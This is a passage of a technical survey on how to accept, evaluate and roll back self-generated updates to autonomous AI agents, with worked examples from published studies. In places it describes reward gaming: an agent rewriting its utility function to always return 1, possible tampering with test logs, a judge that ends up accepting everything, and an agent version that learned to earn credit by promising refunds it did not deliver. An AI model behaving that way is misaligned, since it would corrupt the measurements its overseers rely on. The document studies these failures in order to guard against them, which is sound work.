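Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, handles this by comparing the candidate with two versions. The candidate must beat the incumbent on a main objective by a set margin, and must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on any protected ability. If the company lets the agent score at most 1 point below the original agent on complaints, the total loss after ten changes is still at most 1 point, provided that every test gave the correct result.

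If the company later wants a newer reference, Lonkar requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with its own tolerance and its own share of the error budget. If every test has a tolerance of 1 point, then after three replacements the current agent can be up to 4 points worse than the original. Losses still accumulate, but only when the company replaces the reference, and it can calculate the limit in advance.

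### When the evaluator favours the candidate

An error budget covers bad luck in the choice of tasks. It does not cover an evaluator that systematically overrates the new version. Lonkar therefore adds a second sample, on which both the everyday evaluator and a trusted reference procedure, such as human reviewers with a fixed protocol, score the candidate and the version it must beat. The gate uses this sample to estimate how much the evaluator overstates the gain. It then accepts only if the following quantity clears the required margin:

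d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

Here d̄ is the average gain on n test tasks according to the everyday evaluator, and w̄ is the average overstatement on m calibration tasks. The square roots allow for sampling error in the two samples. Their error rates are e and c, which the gate takes from an error budget for the whole run.

Lonkar tested this by simulating 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The gate required a gain of 0.05. When the evaluator overstated every gain by 0.25, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About 3 campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so this gate failed in almost every campaign that contained one. The calibrated gate accepted no harmful candidates.

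An evaluator bias of 0.25 made a harmful candidate's true change of −0.10 look like a gain of 0.15, well above the required 0.05. With a bias of 0.10, the apparent gain was zero, and even the uncalibrated gate rejected every harmful candidate. The simulation therefore shows that this failure is possible, but it does not measure how often real evaluators cause it, and Lonkar did not test a real agent.

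Calibration works only if the calibration tasks resemble those in the main test. In another simulation, the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in calibration. The calibrated gate then accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. This could happen to the company if it calibrated its judge on short, simple requests and then tested the agent on long ones, where a confident tone hides more mistakes.

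The method also needs many tasks. With 5,000 in each sample, the calibrated gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates, depending on the bias; with 20,000, it accepted all of them. For a true gain 0.10 above the required margin and three separate requirements, Lonkar calculates that about 17,000 test tasks and 68,000 calibration tasks are enough for one requirement of the first candidate. The trusted procedure must score both versions on all 68,000 calibration tasks. By the same formula, it could test the candidate directly, without the everyday evaluator, on about 4,200 tasks. A fresh calibration for every candidate therefore makes sense only if the evaluator's errors vary much less than this worst-case bound assumes. Using one calibration for many candidates would require less trusted scoring, but the company would need grounds to believe that the evaluator's bias stays the same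 when the agent's style changes.

### Good changes that the gate cannot confirm

When an agent behind a strict gate stops improving, it may have run out of good ideas, or the gate may lack the data to recognise them. Cai and colleagues separate these two causes in their theory of reliable self-evolution. They set a target for each change, with a minimum gain from tasks that the incumbent fails and a maximum average change on tasks that it solves. The gate treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. If Z is the incumbent's failure rate, L the gain from failed tasks and D the permitted change, the overall gain is at least

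L − (1 − Z)D

With Z = 0.4 and D = 0.05, the customer-service agent's rewrite would have to gain more than 3 points from failed tasks, plus an allowance for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than a chosen limit, the guaranteed gains add up over the run with probability at least one minus that limit. This rule therefore avoids bio-creep in the overall score.

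Let P be the probability that one attempt to write a change meets the target. Let P⁺ be the probability that it meets the target by a margin wide enough to survive measurement error. If the agent makes N attempts, the probability R of adopting a change that meets the target satisfies

(1 − β)[1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ] ≤ R ≤ 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

where β is the probability that any of the measurements misses the true value by more than its stated error. Suppose 10% of attempts meet the target but only 1% do so by a wide margin. With ten attempts and β = 0.05, the probability of adopting a good change lies between 9% and 65%. More test data narrows the required margin and brings P⁺ closer to P. If P is close to zero, more testing will not help, and the agent needs a better way of writing changes.

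The gate can also reject every change when the agent is already good. An agent that solves 96% of its tasks has at most 4 points left to gain. With D = 0.05, a change must gain more than 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points on the failed tasks, so none can pass. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that uses each candidate's measured loss on solved tasks instead of assuming the maximum, so it can approve a small gain from a candidate that loses nothing. Testing still takes more runs as the agent approaches 100%, because smaller gains are harder to tell from losses. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum number of candidate runs that their theorem requires.

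In an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, researchers looked for the cause of stalled progress. Three methods of writing changes produced 96 outputs each. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs met the target, which was a gain of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on solved ones. Only 2 of the 288 outputs passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks for each of four starting situations.

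This suggests that the gate rejected many changes that met the target, but the target was loose. By the formula above with D = 0.50, a 5-point gain guarantees an overall improvement only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The percentages are also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3% to 48% for the lowest-scoring method. They therefore do not show that a quarter or more of the changes were real improvements.

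The evidence is stronger for one rejected candidate, which Cai and colleagues examined with fresh runs. With 95% confidence, it improved the overall score on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points. In the original validation, its estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points. But with only 48 tasks, the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8 points, below the required 5, so the gate rejected the candidate.

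## Changing the evaluator without losing the comparison

The tests described so far compare two versions of an agent using the same evaluator. Over a year of nightly changes, the company will have to correct that evaluator, and the difference between this month's score and last month's will then reflect changes in both the agent and the evaluator.

### Scores that moved while the models stayed the same

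FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians and maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which is 42% in all (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62%.

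The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts. An acceptance test that compared a candidate agent's score on the corrected set with the current agent's score on the original set would have counted the rise as an improvement in the agent.

How to repair old scores depends on what was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. For one problem, the grading program was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers. For the other, the problem statement was wrong. Because the saved answers were to a different question, Epoch AI had to rerun models on the corrected problem, and it did so only for those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Epoch AI had also changed the test conditions in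 November 2025, when it gave models ten times as many tokens (units of text) because more and more models were running out. It then reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models.

A change in the analysis can move scores without touching the tasks or the answers. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

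P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of β until 3 March 2026, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross the 50% line at a longer task length for a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks in the set, and at a shorter task length for a weak model.

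The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart eleven days earlier, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Because the size and direction of the change varied by model, no single factor converts old horizons to new ones.

METR also describes how the fitted horizon can fall when an agent's results improve. When its analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. A gate that used this measure would reject an agent whose only change was to stop failing easy tasks.

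Some revisions replace one reasonable method with another rather than correct a mistake. Fitting other plausible curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, although METR found no sign that the model had trained on them. A company that picks among such methods after seeing the results can get the answer it wants in almost any close comparison, so it should choose the new method before it sees the current candidate's score.

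A company also has to revise an evaluator when its agents become too capable for it to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

An agent that improves against a learned judge can also reach a point where the judge accepts everything it produces. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which an agent wrote scientific papers and a fixed language-model reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. Its decisions on papers written by people matched the real ones only about 78% of the time, so its approval of all 75 was weak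 evidence that they were well written.

### Which standard should judge a new standard

If the company uses the old evaluator to decide whether to adopt a new one, the old evaluator's mistakes bias the decision towards keeping it. For example, the old FrontierMath answer key would mark a corrected answer wrong. If the company uses the new evaluator to decide, a judge that passes everything would pass its own test.

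Everitt and his co-authors studied the corresponding choice for an idealised agent that can rewrite its own utility function, the rule it uses to value outcomes. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface. Submitting a certain string instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how each values the future, which determines whether it submits the string.

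A hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its way of choosing actions could never change. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts how a modification will change its later actions.

Suppose the customer-service agent could replace its goal of resolving requests with a rule that gives every reply full marks. It will resolve 70% of requests if it keeps the goal, but 20% if it switches, because the new rule doesn't reward resolving them.

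| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.70 | 1.00 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.70 | 0.70 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.70 | 0.20 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches because it will be satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may switch by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and his co-authors prove that every optimal policy for this agent is essentially non-modifying in the situations it reaches. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster while behaving the same.

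The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, so no rewrite could improve its choices. This is not true of any real agent. The proof also assumes that the utility functions and the agent's beliefs about its environment do not depend on which modifications it has made. The model covers only changes to the agent itself, not tampering with the evidence it receives, for example by editing its own test logs. The researchers treat such tampering in a separate paper.

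The result supports judging a proposed evaluator by the company's present goal, taking into account the effects on later versions, rather than by the present evaluator. The goal is to resolve customers' requests, and the test suite measures imperfectly how often the agent does this. If the company copied the realistic agent's rule exactly but replaced the utility function with the test suite, it would protect every wrong answer in the suite. But the company cannot compute the goal directly either, so it needs an anchor, which is a set of cases where it knows the right verdict.

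### Replacing the evaluator in epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, an extension of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, applies this idea to a running search. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains agents for the tasks, evaluators for those agents, and another agent that edits the whole workspace. The same search can therefore produce better evaluators as well as better agents. The anchor and the program that runs the scoring are outside the workspace, and no agent can edit them.

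Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every agent that needs a judge.
2. Meanwhile the search produces challengers, new evaluators that might replace the frozen one, and scores them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the highest anchor score becomes the evaluator for the next epoch if it beats the incumbent. The incumbent wins ties.
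4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and recomputes all averages and rankings.
5. It scores an old agent again only when the search returns to that agent, and it uses the agent's saved outputs where it can.

Step 3 selects evaluators by their agreement with the anchor, not by how highly they rate the current agents. If the search selected them by the scores they gave, it would behave like the hedonistic agent and drift towards the evaluators that give the highest scores.

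The anchor score also accounts for small samples. For an evaluator with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes what the evaluator's true accuracy might be. A challenger with 5 correct verdicts out of 5 gets about 0.61, and an incumbent with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so the incumbent stays even though its raw accuracy is lower.

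Step 4 erases the old records so that the system doesn't average verdicts based on different standards. Suppose a lenient judge passed 45 of version A's 50 replies, and a stricter judge then took over and passed 35 of version B's 50. If the old records were kept, A would lead by 90% to 70%. But the stricter judge might pass only 30 of A's replies, which would make B better by the current standard. Rescaling A's old score would not solve this because, as with METR's correction, the change in score can differ from one version to the next.

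The system keeps any record that did not involve the old evaluator. For the customer-service agent, if a judge that rates replies were replaced, the system would keep a program's check that a refund reached the right account. It would have to discard results on any conversations the old judge had helped choose for the test, even if a different evaluator graded them. Each record therefore lists the evaluators that influenced how the system generated, sampled, replayed or scored the case.

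Re-scoring old agents costs money, so the researchers set checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the system would re-score at most 16,383 records, even if it replaced the evaluator and re-scored everything at every checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the maximum would be about 750,000. However, with the wider spacing, a poor evaluator installed late in the run stays in place for thousands of evaluations.

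Within an epoch, each agent has a fixed probability of passing each task, so the theory of search with a fixed evaluator applies. Its guarantees do not extend across epochs because the agent's objective changes, and the certificates of a Statistical Gödel Machine would also lapse when the epoch changes. Even within an epoch, the guarantee requires everything else to stay fixed. Iacob and colleagues note that this condition can fail if a provider updates a model or a tool returns different results from one call to the next.

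In a control run without erasure, the ranking of agents barely changed when the evaluator was replaced, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. Evaluator replacements stopped as outdated records built up. The final reviewer in that run matched the anchor 92.9% of the time, against 95.0% with erasure. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the comparison does not show that erasure produced a better evaluator. The case for erasure rests mainly on the argument that a mix of outdated and current records has no clear meaning.

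### How much accuracy a series of replacements can lose

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact accuracy on the anchor. If the system compares evaluators on every anchor case, each replacement must raise Q by at least one case, so accuracy never falls and there can be no more replacements than cases. In practice, the system often has only an estimate b(e) from some of the cases. If every estimate is within η of the truth and the system picks the evaluator with the highest one, then

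Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(best) − η ≥ Q(best) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

where "best" is the candidate with the highest true accuracy. The system may overrate the evaluator it picks by η and underrate the one it passes over by η, which gives the factor of 2.

With η = 0.03, one replacement can lower accuracy by as much as 0.06. If the system makes new estimates each time, five replacements can lower it by 0.30, for example from 0.90 to 0.60. A coin toss would score 0.50 on an anchor where half the cases deserve a pass. This accumulated loss is bio-creep again, now in the evaluator instead of the agent. The bound is for the worst case, in which every estimate is wrong by the full amount in the harmful direction, so an actual run would rarely lose so much.

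The company can stop the losses from adding up by keeping the first evaluator as a permanent reference and installing a challenger only if its estimated Q is at least as high as the first evaluator's. The argument above then gives Q(new) ≥ Q(first) − 2η, so the total loss stays within 0.06 after any number of replacements. This works as long as every estimate is within η of the true value, which becomes harder to ensure as the search tries more challengers on the same cases.

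Keeping the error to 0.03 also takes many cases. By Hoeffding's bound, about 2,050 random cases are enough to estimate one evaluator's accuracy to within 0.03 with 95% confidence. Several of the anchors used by Iacob and colleagues have 100 validation cases. The system can measure accuracy on those 100 exactly by using all of them, but by the same bound, the result may differ from accuracy on all similar cases by up to about 0.14. An evaluator's accuracy can therefore rise steadily on the anchor without improving on the company's actual work.

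### Reviewers that accept too much

An evaluator that agrees with an anchor of human work can still misjudge an agent's work. In the experiments on scientific papers, the anchor was a set of human-written papers with their real accept or reject decisions. The best reviewer from the baseline search agreed with 88% of these decisions, but it accepted the agents' papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written papers.

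Iacob and colleagues responded with an adversarial pool. Whenever the system replaces a reviewer, it collects the agent-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Later reviewers gain credit for rejecting them:

score = ½ × (accuracy on papers that deserve acceptance) + ¼ × (accuracy on papers that deserve rejection) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected)

The search then selected a reviewer instructed not to be swayed by fluent writing alone. It accepted 32% of the human papers in the test set and 29% to 31% of the agents' papers, so it was about equally strict with both. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Half of the 100 test papers had actually been accepted, so these figures imply that it accepted about 31 of those 50 and about 1 of the 50 that had been rejected. It therefore achieved equal treatment partly by rejecting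 about 19 human papers that had been accepted.

Equal acceptance rates do not prove that the reviewer is right about the agents' papers, because nobody had established how many of them deserved acceptance. In the pool, every acceptance of an agent's paper by the old reviewer counts as a mistake, which penalises a reviewer for recognising a good paper. If the agents' papers are worse on average, even a rate of 30% is too high.

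The pool also weakens the guarantee about replacements. Its contents change each time, so the score no longer measures the same thing in every epoch. If δ is the largest change in any evaluator's score caused by the new pool, the possible loss per replacement grows from 2η to 2η + δ. The pool carries a quarter of the weight, so δ can be as large as 0.25. The company could limit this loss by requiring a minimum accuracy on the anchor alone before it considers the pool.

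### Did better evaluators lead to better agents?

Iacob and colleagues' most prominent result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks. They ran one search that evaluated the coding agent with tests alone, and another that added a code reviewer, a language-model agent that reads each patch and accepts or rejects it. The reviewer could also improve during the search. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The coder from the search with the reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from the tests-only search.

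The coders solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks, a difference of only 2. Even if those 2 tasks were the only ones on which they differed, two equally good coders would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction one time in four. Each figure also comes from a single search. The lead was 2 tasks at medium reasoning effort and 1 task at high effort. A similar comparison on Polyglot gave 71.7% against 69.9%, a difference of 3 tasks out of 166 held-out tasks.

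The reviewer's verdicts also cannot easily explain the lead on DeepSWE. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three of those replacements came before it produced the winning coder. By then, the reviewers' anchor scores had risen from 0.03 to 0.22. Iacob and colleagues checked the verdicts against the tests and found that every reviewer before the last had accepted 82% to 100% of the failing patches and 89% to 100% of the passing ones, so their verdicts carried almost no information about which patches passed.

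The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, was much stricter. The comparison below covers 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer judged.

| | Earlier reviewers | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts passing patches | 89% | 47% |
| Accepts failing patches | 85% | 19% |
| Difference | 4 points | 28 points |

The value in the last row determines how much of a real gain shows up in a reviewer's scores. If a coder improves by 10 points, its acceptance rate rises by 0.4 points under the earlier reviewers and by 2.8 under the last one. A reviewer that rejects more than half of all correct patches can therefore give a search seven times as much information as one that accepts nearly everything. However, the last reviewer took over only after the search had produced the winning coder.

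Another explanation is that work on the reviewer helped the coder indirectly. In that search, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that both agents used or changed both agents at once. Chance could also explain the result, and only repeated searches could distinguish between the two explanations.

Iacob and colleagues did repeat one experiment, in which they changed the tasks instead of a judge. An agent wrote reward functions, the rules that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. In five searches, the robot trained only on open ground. In another five, the system added wider and wider obstacles as the search went on. On a held-out jumping task, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without them. The average score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. This gives some support to the idea that an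 evaluator that gets harder can help, though five searches in each group are too few to settle it.

The evidence on proof grading is less clear. On 548 proofs with human grades, the full system's grader matched the human grade 67.3% of the time, and a grader evolved with the search's own evaluator held fixed matched it 65.7% of the time. The proofs covered only 20 problems, and the confidence intervals run from about 56% to 77%, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from replacing the evaluator.

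### Scoring the same versions with both evaluators

Erasing old scores prevents false comparisons but discards what the company knew about earlier versions. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures instead of better performance. To tell which has happened, the company can freeze the versions it wants to compare, score them all with both the old and new evaluators, and also score them against a protected reference that the agent cannot change and that neither evaluator helped to build.

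Suppose the customer-service company replaced its original agent with version A, and later replaced A with version B. It then finds that its judge gives credit when the agent only promises a refund. A new judge checks the order to see whether the money was sent. Human reviewers supply the reference verdicts, and each version has answered the same 100 requests.

| Version | Old judge | New judge | Human reviewers |
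|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 55 | 56 |
| A | 64 | 61 | 61 |
| B | 69 | 58 | 57 |

Both judges prefer A to the original, so that acceptance stands. But B's lead of 5 points over A under the old judge becomes a deficit of 3 under the new one. The human reviewers also rate B below A. Version B had learned to make more promises, and the company would not have adopted it if it had used the new judge from the start. (With only 100 requests, these gaps could also be luck.)

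Now suppose the next candidate, C, scores 62 with the new judge. If the company compares this with B's recorded score of 69, C seems to have lost 7 points. The difference has two parts:

C(new) − B(old) = [C(new) − B(new)] + [B(new) − B(old)]
62 − 69 = (62 − 58) + (58 − 69) = 4 − 11

The agent improved by 4 points from B to C, but the change of judge lowered the score by 11. A company that had not scored B with both judges would have seen a 7-point drop and rejected C, even though C was better. If the new judge gave higher scores than the old one, the same mistake would lead the company to accept candidates that were no better.

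When two evaluators disagree, the reference is needed to determine which is more accurate. If the human reviewers had scored B at 68, the company should have kept B and looked for a fault in the new judge.

Human review is expensive, but to decide which judge is more accurate, the company only needs to review the replies on which the two disagree. On all the others, the judges are either both right or both wrong. Suppose that, of version B's 100 replies, 13 pass only with the old judge and 2 pass only with the new one. If the human reviewers agree with the new judge on 12 of these 15 and with the old judge on 3, the new judge is right on 9 more of the 100 replies than the old one.

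Both judges may be wrong about some of those 85 replies. If both pass a reply that quotes the wrong returns policy, the company won't catch the error by reviewing only their disagreements. It therefore also needs human verdicts on a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, drawn from more than one version, because a judge that is accurate on A's plain replies may be less accurate on B's confident ones.

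Saved replies are enough when the company replaces only the judge, because it can grade them again, as Epoch AI did after it found the fault in its grader. If the company rewrites the requests, adds a product or allows more time, it has to run the old versions again, so it needs working copies of them, including the exact model behind them. If that model is a remote service that the provider has since updated, the company can no longer run version A in the form that scored 64, and only its saved replies can still be compared.

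### What an anchor can and cannot teach

Each method so far relies on trusted cases, and critics can object that the evaluator will never become better than those cases. Iacob and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a weak, noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good anchor limits them to the distinctions it already contains. If the company's anchor has no case about gift cards, two judges that differ only on gift cards get the same anchor score, so the incumbent keeps its place even if the challenger handles gift cards far better.

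An anchor with mistakes can also make a good evaluator lose to a worse one. Suppose 10 of the anchor's 100 trusted verdicts are wrong. An evaluator that is right on every case scores 90. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a former policy that the company no longer applies, another evaluator can learn the pattern, reproduce 6 of the mistakes and score 96, so the system replaces the better evaluator with the worse one. Random mistakes do less damage because an evaluator can't learn to predict them.

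A third difficulty is that cases in the anchor may differ from those in use, as with the code reviewers on DeepSWE. Each rejected patch in the anchor came from one of three other models and was the available failure closest to being correct. On average, these patches passed 91% of the benchmark's tests. The reviewers' anchor scores rose early on, but this did not lead them to reject the failing patches that the coder produced.

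The anchor is needed only to choose between evaluators, and an evaluator can contain rules that are more general than the cases used to choose it. The proof grader in Iacob and colleagues' experiments started with four labels and no marking scheme. During the search, it gained a procedure for listing a proof's key steps and checking each one, and later a rule to give credit to valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. Rules like these can apply to problems outside the anchor, but the company can find out whether they work there only by using new trusted cases.

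Objectives such as the adversarial pool can also push an evaluator beyond the anchor, although they add their own assumptions. Having people extend the anchor is more direct. When the company starts to sell gift cards, its staff can write and label gift-card cases before any agent or judge has seen them. They can also add cases where the old and new judges disagree, once human reviewers have settled them.

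The company must be able to correct the anchor too, since FrontierMath's problems had also passed expert vetting before Epoch AI found faults in 42% of them. An agent that could make these corrections could remove the cases it fails, so people responsible for the company's goal must make them. An AI system can still do much of the search for faults, as one did for Epoch AI by flagging suspect problems for people to review. After a correction, the company scores the current judge and its predecessor on both versions of the anchor. If the correction changes which judge scores higher, the decision to replace the earlier judge depended on the mistakes, and the company has to reconsider the agents that the current judge has approved since.

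## Restoring an earlier version of the agent

The new judge and the human reviewers both rated version B of the customer-service agent below version A, so the company wants to restore version A. If B differed from A only in its prompt, an engineer could paste in the old text. But while it was in service, B may also have changed a tool's definition, saved notes to its memory and registered code that runs whenever a message arrives. The company's recovery semantics must therefore specify which parts of the agent to restore and how closely they must match their earlier state.

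### What counts as the same version

The strictest standard for restoring an agent is that its files match the earlier version byte for byte. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that meets this standard for the files an agent edits. Before a tool writes to a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git, which stores successive versions of files. To return to an earlier turn, the harness writes back the saved contents of every file changed since then. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a saved file reads back as the bytes it replaced, assuming that Git returns what it stored. The saved copies last only until Git's routine clean-up deletes them, so the company has to decide how far back it may want to go.

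A looser standard is equivalent state on declared surfaces, where a surface is one kind of stored state, such as the settings or the list of tools. The company declares which surfaces a change affects and what counts as a match on each. For example, the order of settings in a file usually does not matter, but the order in which components process a message does.

The company can also ignore the restored agent's contents and require only that it behave equivalently to the earlier version on test tasks. This criterion is the closest to what customers notice, but it covers only the tested tasks.

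| Standard | What the company compares | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Saved files or weights | The provider has updated the model that reads the restored prompt |
| Equivalent state on declared surfaces | Settings, tools and other declared parts | Notes in a database that nobody declared |
| Equivalent behaviour on test tasks | Which tasks the agent solves | Different contents that give the same results on these tasks |

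If a restored agent behaves like the earlier version, that is only weak evidence that the two have the same contents. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five language models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests, then trained them further on ordinary data that contained a few refusals. One model refused 60 of 100 harmful prompts before the edit, 4 after it, and 62 after the further training, so a behavioural test would suggest that the original model had been restored. Yet across all the models, the training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. The models had apparently learned to refuse in a way that worked around the edit, and they might differ from the originals on requests outside the test.

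Users sometimes want only a partial restoration. The system in *Planarian* (2026) restores the files and remote data an agent has been working on but leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the agent still knows which attempts failed. This helps in the middle of a task. But if version B learned to promise refunds from notes in its memory, and the company restores everything except those notes, version A may start making the same promises.

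Restoring the old files can also be insufficient. Lonkar lists other things that a recovery may need, including information about compatible data formats, tool and interface versions, routing settings and any steps for converting data back. If version B stored order numbers in a new format, version A may be unable to read them, even if its own code is restored exactly.

### Recording what a change will overwrite

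Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, propose that an agent should show that it can undo a change to its harness before it adopts the change. They use the standard of equivalent state on declared surfaces. In their simplest example, a change raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the settings contain only the 60, and nothing in them reveals the earlier value. The procedure therefore saves that value first:

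1. A capture program records what the change will overwrite. Here it records that the timeout setting exists and that its value is 30.
2. The harness applies the change, and the setting becomes 60.
3. A recovery program reads the record and writes 30 back.
4. A checker compares the result with the state before the change.

A capture program w records information from the agent's earlier state s, and a recovery program u uses that information to undo a change m. The recovered state, u(m(s), w(s)), must be equivalent to s.

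An undo that always writes 30 would also pass this test, but only because the timeout started at 30. The table shows the results for other starting states.

| Timeout before the change | After the change | Undo that always writes 30 | Undo that uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 (correct) | 30 (correct) |
| 45 | 60 | 30 (wrong) | 45 (correct) |
| No such setting | 60 | 30 (wrong) | No such setting (correct) |

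In the last row, the capture program records that the setting did not exist, so the recovery program deletes it. Writing any value instead would leave a setting that could override a default elsewhere in the code. *EASE* (2026) makes the same distinctions for an agent's skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task. Rollback removes a skill that the edit added, restores the previous text of a skill that the edit modified, and reinstates a skill that the edit deleted.

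An ordered chain of components is harder to restore. Suppose each message to the customer-service agent passes through a login check and then a logger. A change puts a rate limiter, which blocks customers who send too many messages, at the front of the chain. If the chain had no rate limiter before, the undo can simply remove it. If the chain already had a limiter in third place and the change moved it to the front, removing it would leave the chain without a limiter, and putting it in second place would change which messages reach the logger. The capture program therefore has to record every component's position, and the recovery program needs an operation that restores the whole order.

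Some changes affect several surfaces at once. If a change adds a component to the chain and then registers a listener (code that runs when a certain event occurs), the recovery program removes the listener first and then restores the chain. This order prevents the listener from running after the component it may depend on is gone. A change can also open a network connection. The capture program can't record the connection's identifier in advance because it doesn't exist until the connection is open, so the change returns a receipt identifying the connection that the recovery program should close.

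Sah and colleagues ran each change and its undo from 50 different starting states. The model that wrote the recovery program could see the program's results on 10 of them, and the program had to succeed on all 10. Of the 40 hidden states, 20 varied the existing contents, for example by deleting a setting, and 20 had a different structure, such as extra components at the front of the chain. The program had to succeed on at least 19 states in each group of 20. The researchers derived this threshold from an approximate confidence interval and a required success rate of 85%. The approximation is poor for samples this small. An exact calculation shows that 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. However, every decision stayed the same when the researchers pooled the 40 hidden states and used a better interval.

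### Changes that worked but failed the recovery test

Sah and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, one attempt at each of 600 tasks that called for a change to a simulated harness. They counted a change as an improvement in capability if it did what the task required, so the results do not show whether such changes would help an agent serve customers.

| What the change affected | Worked and passed the recovery test | Worked but failed the recovery test | Did not work |
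|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Chains of components | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| Listeners | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several surfaces | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 281 | 197 | 122 |

Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) failed the recovery test. A gate that checked only whether a change worked would have accepted all 197. The timeout example illustrates the method but not these failures, because every working change to a setting also passed the recovery test. For chains of components, only 1 working change in 76 passed.

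The model then had up to four attempts to repair each failed recovery, with feedback from the checker. It could rewrite the capture and recovery programs but not the change itself, because it could have passed by making the change do less. Sah and colleagues tried four kinds of feedback, and none led to a successful repair in any of the 197 cases. When the model started afresh without feedback, it succeeded in 6.

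The same approach had worked well on 120 changes whose recovery programs the researchers had deliberately damaged. The model repaired 114 of them when given feedback about the type of fault. All 120 had a known solution that used only the operations available to the model, whereas most of the 197 failures did not.

Those operations make up a recovery language. The basic language could record and restore settings, prompts, tools and routing. An extended language added chains, listeners, files, network connections and ordered recovery across several surfaces. To test what each language could undo, Sah and colleagues wrote a fixed program that had full access to the earlier state and tried to undo each change by reversing its steps. It undid 48 of the 197 changes with the basic language and 191 with the extended one. The remaining 6 failed because of known faults in the program, such as confusing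 a tool's name with its identifier, so they may be recoverable too.

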